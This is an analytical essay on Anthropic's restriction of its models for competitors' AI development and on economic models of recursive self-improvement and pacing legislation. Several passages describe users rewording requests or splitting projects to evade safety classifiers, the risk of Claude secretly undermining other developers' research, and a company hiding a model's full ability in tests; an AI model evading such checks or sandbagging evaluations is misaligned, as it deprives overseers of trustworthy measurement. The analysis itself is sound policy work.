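Lambert doubts that such a position could last. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argues that a private company will not keep sole control of a technology this powerful, because governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open. Lambert cites Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department earlier in 2026. The department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain after Anthropic objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,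 *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Lambert concludes that many developers working in the open would be safer. Someone who trusts Anthropic more than the department could draw the opposite lesson from the same dispute, since the company was able to refuse the terms.

Wider access also has dangers, because it strengthens careless developers as well as careful ones, and having more laboratories near the frontier would make a slowdown harder to negotiate. It also wouldn't spread power evenly, since a company with a hundred thousand chips gains far more from a research assistant than a university with eight. Howard's rule would therefore probably lead to several dominant laboratories instead of one. That would reduce the risk of a single company acting unchecked, but it would do less for people who object to a handful of companies controlling the technology.

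### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of protectionism

Anthropic's main reason, given in the system card, was concern about accelerating AI development as a whole, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also stop people who ignored them.

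After the reversal, Anthropic also gave a national security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most from them. The company did not want foreign adversaries to weaken this advantage by using Claude to optimise their own chips.

Chinese developers who reach Claude through resellers can get around an account ban by opening a new account, but an automatic check examines every request, whoever sends it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). They could still use older Claude models.

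The restriction slows AI development overall only if outsiders were about to make substantial frontier progress with Fable and that progress matters more than Anthropic's own progress with the model. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic is weak evidence about the first condition, because a few well-equipped laboratories could account for most of the progress while generating hardly any of the traffic.

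The second premise is doubtful. Anthropic has more chips than almost any of the organisations it restricts, and it used Mythos 5 extensively before release. Mythos also wrote or adapted almost all of the kernels for AMD's chips, as Tom Brown told investors. Those chips may not be among the "non-standard" ones in the current restriction, but an outsider's request to Fable for the same kind of help with a less common chip could be passed to Opus.

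Anthropic applied a different standard to itself. In June, it concluded that Mythos 5 did not belong in its risk category for automated research, because the model was not close to replacing its researchers and AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. The restriction on outsiders took effect at a much lower level of capability. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which otherwise defends the restriction, points out the tension between the two judgements. In November, shortly after METR's report, Anthropic again decided that its newest model did not belong in the category. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes that decision.

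The policy also costs Anthropic very little. If the affected requests brought in 0.03% of its $17.0 billion third-quarter revenue, that would be about $5 million, and the company still earns money when Opus answers them. Other customers keep paying for Fable, and those whose settings permit it keep supplying training data.

Critics therefore suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. Lambert described the hidden limit as a quiet way to entrench the company's market position, and asked why it did not use the same open fallback as for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic adopted that fallback two days later, which removed the inconsistency but did not address the suspected commercial motive. Ball thought the episode would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a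 week before the release, which encouraged such suspicions.

Mowshowitz replied that a company may legitimately refuse to let competitors use its best model to build rival products, whether for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's right to impose the restriction, but it does not show that the restriction makes AI development safer.

How Anthropic runs the restriction provides some evidence about its purpose. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement mentions no equivalent route for AI developers, however good their safeguards. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, defines the restricted category as requests that could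 help with "the development of competing AI models". Both details fit a commercial motive at least as well as an aim of stopping unsafe developers. Anthropic's concern about safety may still be genuine, because it would treat its rivals in much the same way under either motive.

### Telling frontier development from ordinary machine learning

Anthropic enforces the restriction with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of a prohibited task. Prohibited AI development is hard to detect because a frontier laboratory and a small research group often need the same code. A program that divides training among many machines works for a language model or a weather model. A faster kernel can help a laboratory train its next system or a hospital run an existing one more cheaply.

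The research firm SemiAnalysis complained in June that Fable 5 did poor work on GPU inference software, which runs trained models on common AI chips. Such software is useful to frontier laboratories, but also to thousands of companies that will never train a large model. While the limit was hidden, SemiAnalysis could not be sure whether Anthropic had weakened the answers or the model had made mistakes.

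Genuine requests for help with frontier development are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose 100 in every million requests concern frontier development and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, which make up more than 90% of its flags. To make even half of its flags correct, Anthropic would have to reduce that error rate to about one in 10,000.

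Making the limit visible probably increased the number of false alarms. As Mowshowitz explains, a determined user can learn from a visible notice which requests get through. A rival could reword a question until the notice stopped appearing, or divide a large project into harmless-looking pieces, so Anthropic has to apply the limit to a broader range of requests. Mowshowitz still preferred the visible version, even if it affected ten times as many requests. If the limit were hidden, any user who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage, even though Anthropic would have left the great majority of these users' requests alone.

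Keeping the limit secret would also have damaged research on the model itself. A university group measuring Fable 5's ability to train other models might have unknowingly published a score for the weakened version. In its own assessment of the model, Anthropic also considers the danger that Claude might secretly undermine research at other AI developers. A hidden, deliberate limit would have made it harder for those developers to recognise when Claude's help was worse in ways Anthropic had not intended.

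Fable 5's other filters show how broad a visible safeguard can be. The day after the release, Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and the biology filter passed the question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic soon fixed that case. Andrej Karpathy, who was by then working at Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic acknowledges that ordinary machine-learning work can still trigger the restriction on frontier development. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an old training script in a project folder could affect a request about something else. By September, however, the company had measured few false alarms in this category and was charging customers for requests it blocked before the model produced any output. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, since a thousand mistakes among a million requests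 is only 0.1%, even if they make up most of the flags.

A limit on internal use would need the same boundary inside the laboratory. In examples from Anthropic's system card, staff used Mythos 5 to translate prompts for safety tests, add a setting to Claude Code and strengthen an automated system for testing agents. The first looks like safety work and the second like ordinary product engineering. The third is harder to classify, because better tests help a company both find dangerous behaviour and identify what to improve in the next model.

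The laboratory would at least know why its staff made each request, whereas with a classifier the purpose has to be inferred from the text. But the laboratory would also decide which purposes counted as AI research, and its researchers could keep using the model for any borderline work that it called safety or product work.

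## How much progress would remain if only internal use were limited

If Anthropic stopped using its own models for AI research and nothing else changed, it would probably keep about 60% of its current pace of progress. Other assumptions give estimates from a third to almost nine-tenths. The effect on acceleration is harder to estimate. A limit on internal use would remove most of the core loop, in which better models find better algorithms. It would leave the slower economic loops, in which revenue from better models pays for chips and data.

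### The pace that would remain

METR did not estimate what a limit on internal use would leave, but its figures allow a simple calculation. Take Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as 1. METR's benchmark measurement puts the present pace at 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI assistance causes 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, and the pace without it is

1.9 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.18

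This is 62% of the present pace. The table repeats the calculation for other values. The 1.4 is METR's estimate with models from all developers included, and 3 is near the top of the range METR would not have found surprising. The 44% comes from how Tadepalli divides the credit between AI assistance and extra chips.

| Present pace (old pace = 1) | AI causes 44% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
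|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 87% remains | 77% remains | 71% remains |
| 1.9 | 79% remains | 62% remains | 53% remains |
| 3.0 | 71% remains | 47% remains | 33% remains |

In the middle column, a level of capability that Anthropic would otherwise reach in 12 months would take about 16 months if the present pace is 1.4, 19 months if it is 1.9, and 26 months if it is 3.

The old pace was already fast. *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, and Todd reports that Epoch AI also found a faster trend starting then. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within the faster period. Coding agents can't have caused that speedup, because Anthropic didn't launch Claude Code until February 2025. If Anthropic followed the general trend, a pace of 1.18 would still be more than twice its 2023 pace.

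Whether that is slow enough depends on the pace the limit's supporters wanted. If they wanted to return to the old pace, the limit would prevent 0.72 of the 0.9 they hoped to prevent, and a fifth of the unwanted progress would still happen. If they wanted half the old pace, to give safety research time to catch up, it would prevent only 0.72 of 1.4, and almost half of the unwanted progress would still happen.

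### What could change the estimate

The calculation assumes that Anthropic would have the same chips, staff and data over time as it would without the limit, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Anthropic would try to make up for the lost assistance. It could run human-designed experiments on the chips that had run research agents, hire more engineers, pay contractors or download an open-weight model. If the rule allowed it, each of these would raise the remaining pace above 62%.

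Slower progress would also reduce the money for research. Suppose a laboratory's revenue triples every year solely because its models improve. If they improved at 62% of the present pace, revenue would roughly double each year instead. The laboratory could then buy fewer chips than the calculation assumes, and after a year or two its models would improve even more slowly.

The old pace included some help from AI, which a strict limit would also remove. If AI contributed a tenth of the old pace, the remainder would be 1.08, or 57% of the present pace. Anthropic has also used up discoveries faster than it has added people and chips. After a year at double speed, it faces problems it would otherwise have reached a year later, with another year's growth in staff and computing power. For a while, its people might therefore work more slowly than the old pace suggests. They may also have lost some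 practice at work they now give to agents.

These figures describe one company in the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, so if that was accurate, a limit would have barely slowed its research at the time. If AI assistance keeps growing, the share of progress that would remain under a limit will fall.

### When progress accelerates without more staff or chips

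A single estimate of pace can't show whether progress would keep speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if a laboratory adds no staff, chips or data from outside the process.

The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a bakery gets 0.5% more bread from 1% more flour, the elasticity of bread with respect to flour is 0.5.

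The simplest version of the model contains only researchers and algorithms. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, the amount of new improvement each month changes by d%. If d is less than 1, the same staff improve the algorithms by a smaller and smaller percentage each month, because discoveries get harder to make. Studies of farming, semiconductors and other industries have found values well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that d alone is too small for acceleration.

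AI that helps with research creates a second route. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability by c%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of new improvements by a%. Going once round this core loop multiplies the two effects. Dividing by 1 − d allows for the growing difficulty of discovery:

core loop = a × c / (1 − d)

Sales add further routes. Suppose 1% more capability raises the laboratory's budget by y%, and that spending on chips and data rises in proportion. One route runs through the next model's training. If t and u are the percentage gains in capability from 1% more training compute and 1% more data, then

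training loop = y × (t + u)

The other route runs through research. The laboratory can buy computing power for experiments or for running AI research assistants. If 1% more of each raises the rate of improvement by e% and k%, then

experiment loop = y × c × (e + k) / (1 − d)

Progress accelerates by itself if the three loops add up to more than 1. At exactly 1, algorithmic efficiency grows by a constant percentage. Below 1, growth slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips for some other reason.

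A total below 1 can still make progress much faster. With a core loop of 0.59, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually produces another 0.59%, which produces another 0.35%, and so on, adding up to about 2.4%. Laboratories also add people and chips every year. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a total below 1. The finding shows that the feedback is strong enough to matter, but not that it would continue if the company stopped growing.

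A complete limit on internal use would reduce a and k to zero at the laboratory itself. A better model would no longer help the staff find algorithms, and more money would no longer buy AI assistants for them. The training loop and the part of the experiment loop that runs through e would survive:

what survives = y × (t + u) + y × c × e / (1 − d)

The usage-data channel is part of u. Outside research has no separate term because the model can describe either one company or a whole economy. For a whole economy, a includes everyone who uses AI to improve algorithms. If a tenth of the useful effect came from outsiders whose results the laboratory adopted, a tenth of the core loop would also remain under a limit on internal use.

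A waiting period such as Anthropic's doesn't set a to zero. It makes the loop turn more slowly but leaves it about as strong.

### The strength of the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, models have gained roughly 4.5 ECI points each time training compute has doubled, or about 15 points each time it has grown tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points. In their notation, this makes c about 6.5.

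They also estimate the return on research effort, which combines people, computing power for experiments and AI assistance. The number of people at leading laboratories and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has also tripled every year, though other estimates range up to tenfold. If effort and efficiency have both tripled every year, 1% more effort goes with 1% more efficiency, so the return is 1.

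It is still unknown how much research effort a laboratory gains from each ECI point. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the core loop passes 1 if each point adds more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop would pass 1 if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on this, so they used a rough comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. The core loop is then

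0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

or 0.56 without rounding. Either figure is well below 1. Since the staff probably overstated their gain, the true average over the period was probably lower.

Another reason to expect a lower figure is that making people four times as productive does not quadruple research effort if the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. In the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, labour has an exponent of 0.55, which would reduce the core loop from 0.56 to about 0.31.

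Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the loop from spending. A company that spends efficiently will spend more on inputs that contribute more. If running AI assistants took 10% of a laboratory's research budget, their estimates of the value of better models relative to more copies would give a core loop of only 0.1 to 0.2. For the loop to reach 1, the assistants would have to take at least half the budget. No laboratory publishes this share, and spending is a poor guide while the technology is changing quickly, because a company may not yet have worked out how much the assistants are worth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its earlier spending was far from settled.

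The average over 16 points may also not reflect a recent increase. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the core loop would now be about 1.1. This assumption is extreme, but much of the gain probably came late, when agents could finish longer tasks.

Anthropic's informal October polls, in which staff reported being about 12 times faster, suggest a stronger loop than the April survey does. But even a twelvefold gain in research effort would reach the threshold only if the new model were no better than Opus 4.8. The best model inside Anthropic in October must have scored higher, so the gain per point would be smaller.

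### The strength of the economic loops

Cunningham and colleagues did not quantify the economic loops. They lacked good estimates of how much money a better model brings in and expected these loops to work more slowly. The growth rates they report still give a rough upper limit for the largest part.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Suppose that models gain 15 ECI points a year and that better models cause all the growth in revenue. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and dividing it by 15 gives a value for y of about 0.07 per point. Multiplying by 6.5, the effect of training compute on capability, gives

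(1.1 / 15) × 6.5 ≈ 0.48

for the training loop, not counting data. The yearly gain of 15 points is only an approximation. At 12 points, the ceiling would be 0.60, and at 20 it would be 0.36. A faster gain lowers it because the same growth in revenue is then spread over more points.

The true value may be far lower. Revenue also grows because customers take time to discover what existing models can do, companies hire salespeople, and cheaper inference makes new uses affordable. A laboratory that stopped improving its models would probably still gain customers for a while. The calculation also assumes that tripling revenue triples training compute, but some of the money goes to salaries and some only raises the price of scarce chips.

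This method can badly overstate the effect, as it does for Anthropic. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, which would put the training loop at 1.1, high enough for sales alone to make progress accelerate indefinitely. But some of that growth probably came at the expense of other companies, and Anthropic's spending on computing rose only about fourfold. Using that spending instead of revenue gives 0.63. If Claude now gains 25 points a year, the figure falls to 0.38, and excluding revenue growth that didn't come from better models would lower it further.

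Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough upper limit for experiments. Their computing power has an exponent of 0.45, so their part of the experiment loop is at most 0.48 × 0.45, or about 0.21.

| Route | Rough value | Under a complete limit on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Better models help the laboratory's researchers | 0.59, possibly 0.31 or less | Removed |
| Sales pay for training compute | At most 0.48 | Survives |
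| Use of products supplies data | Unknown | Survives |
| Sales pay for experiments | At most 0.21 | Survives |
| Sales pay for AI research assistants | Unknown | Removed |

With the higher value for the core loop and the ceilings for the economic loops, the three known parts add up to 1.28, above the threshold of 1. Limiting internal use would reduce the total to 0.69 and prevent self-sustaining acceleration, although sales would still amplify each improvement. If the economic loops are half as strong as their ceilings, the total is about 0.93 with internal use and 0.35 without it, so progress would not accelerate by itself in either case. With the ceilings and the lower core value of 0.31, the total is almost exactly 1. The figures are too uncertain to tell which side of the threshold the industry is on.

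They do suggest that the surviving loops would need unusually favourable conditions to pass the threshold alone. Data is the main gap in that argument, because Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, data from customers could be worth much more than the gains Cursor reported from live use. But much of the data laboratories now use comes from experts and simulated tasks rather than customers, and extra spending on those sources would count only if better models brought in the money.

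The feedback loops that remain under a limit on internal use also depend on how fast models improve. The limit doesn't change how much revenue each ECI point brings in, but models gain fewer points each year, so they add less revenue.

### How quickly money becomes computing power

The sum of the loops shows whether acceleration could sustain itself, but not how soon. The economic loops take longer because much of the money from sales has to pay for data centres and chips that still have to be built.

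Suppose each round of the core loop takes two months and each round of the training loop takes two years. With a strength of 0.59, the core loop would deliver about 88% of its eventual effect in four rounds, or eight months, while the training loop would still be in its first round. A limit on internal use could therefore make a large difference over the next year even if the two loops were equally strong.

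Local opposition can lengthen the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. A laboratory can avoid the wait by renting existing capacity, as Anthropic has done, but this mostly takes chips from other companies.

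Investors can also shorten the delay, because they pay for chips before the chips generate sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets have depended more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, although Anthropic's customers now cover its computing costs. If y measures the whole budget instead of sales, it can rise soon after a laboratory demonstrates a better model. It can also fall quickly if investors lose confidence, even if customers keep paying for the current product.

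Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could change the economy, models this timing in more detail. In each period, part of the economy's output pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. This investment increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Output then rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing capacity quickly than gradually, so better AI doesn't immediately lead to a matching increase in chips.

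In the standard version of GATE, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner will build data centres for models that don't exist yet if their eventual output justifies the cost. Real investors have behaved somewhat like this when financing Anthropic's long contracts, but they can be wrong about what the models will earn. An optional setting adds this uncertainty and lets investors revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment and slow automation. In another setting, investors spend too little on AI research because they don't receive all its benefits.

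In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition on the sum of the loops shows which routes a rule would close. GATE can show how a remaining route might develop over ten or twenty years, with rising costs and limits on energy. But it leaves out the supply of data, and one planner makes all the decisions, so there are no rival laboratories. It also doesn't separate AI that a developer uses itself from AI that it sells, and it would have to do so before anyone could use it to simulate a limit on internal use.

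### Whether the core loop will strengthen

These estimates may understate the effect of a limit, mainly because the core loop is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to be worth more as models improve. For example, going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for researchers, but going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them a good deal. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of how well models and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

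Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A February 2026 forecast by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, is much slower. In his simple model, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. He made the forecast before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, so a forecast using the newer data would probably be earlier.

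A small increase matters more as the total approaches 1. With a core loop of 0.59, a 1% gain eventually grows to 2.4%, but at 0.9 it grows to 10%. If the loop strengthens, progress that needs no internal use will become a smaller share of all progress. The lower rows of the pace table show the same effect, with the remainder falling from 62% to 47% as the present pace rises from 1.9 to 3.

AI may instead speed up some parts of model training and then run out of easy gains there. Suppose two necessary steps each cost $50 and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $55, and it could not fall below $50 even if that step became free. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". Their example is a kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so its speed can at most double. For a year or more, such a spurt could look like the start of a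 lasting acceleration.

They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code against a measurable score, from broad ones that help with most other work. The core loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, while the economic loops need abilities that customers will pay for. If the narrow abilities improve much faster than the broad ones, a limit on internal use would remove the main source of acceleration, and sales would do little to replace it. But coding both helps AI researchers and sells well, so the two kinds of loop have so far depended on many of the same improvements.

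### What four kinds of rule would affect

The loops make it possible to compare a limit on internal use with other ways of slowing progress.

| Rule | Core loop | Training loop | Experiment loop | Outsiders' research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on internal use | Mostly removed | Left | Human-designed experiments left | Left |
| Cap on research compute | Left, but with fewer chips | Compute capped, data left | Capped | Left |
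| Restriction on public release | Left | Weakened over time | Weakened over time | Delayed or prevented |
| Limit on capability growth | Slowed if needed | Slowed if needed | Slowed if needed | Left below the frontier |

A cap on research compute would do almost the reverse of a limit on internal use. However much a laboratory earned, it could not buy larger training runs or more experiments, but its AI assistants could keep looking for ways to get more from the same chips. This is close to the situation described by the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because extra money would no longer bring extra computing power. If the core loop is below 1, progress under the cap would gradually slow, apart from what new staff and data contributed. If the loop is above 1, acceleration might continue despite the cap, although a shortage of experiments would probably soon weaken the loop.

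Restricting public release would reduce a company's revenue, user data and outsiders' access, but it would slow the company's own research only once savings and investment ran short. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A company waiting for approval could still use the model for research unless another rule prevented it.

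A limit on how fast capabilities grow applies to every gain, whatever its source. If a laboratory found a better algorithm, it would have to slow down somewhere else. It could not make up for lost AI assistance by buying more chips or copying a university's method. Outsiders with weaker models could still catch up.

The draft SAFE AI Act would allow the US government to set such a limit. Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations, according to the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would set minimum standards that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations.

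Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the first to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to model development, such as research compute. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under that requirement, ordinary internal use with people directing the agents could continue unless CAISI demanded a great deal of oversight.

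Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. That would cover the weeks when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview and the public did not. The MONITOR Act and a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for such checks, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Measuring capability well enough to limit it would be difficult. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework for relying on measurements that did not exist. It noted that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, and that the framework left CAISI to develop one later with the companies it would be measuring. The SAFE AI Act has the same problem. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR produced estimates of the company's acceleration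 that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. A company close to a legal limit would have a reason to argue for the most favourable method, or to avoid showing a model's full ability in tests. Regulators can count chips more reliably, but a cap on chips would not limit gains from better algorithms.

Slowing the leading American developers could also slow companies that learn from their models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The argument applies to any rule that slows improvement in the leaders' models, including a limit on internal use, but the effect is smaller if distillation explains only part of Chinese progress.

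The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 34 months.
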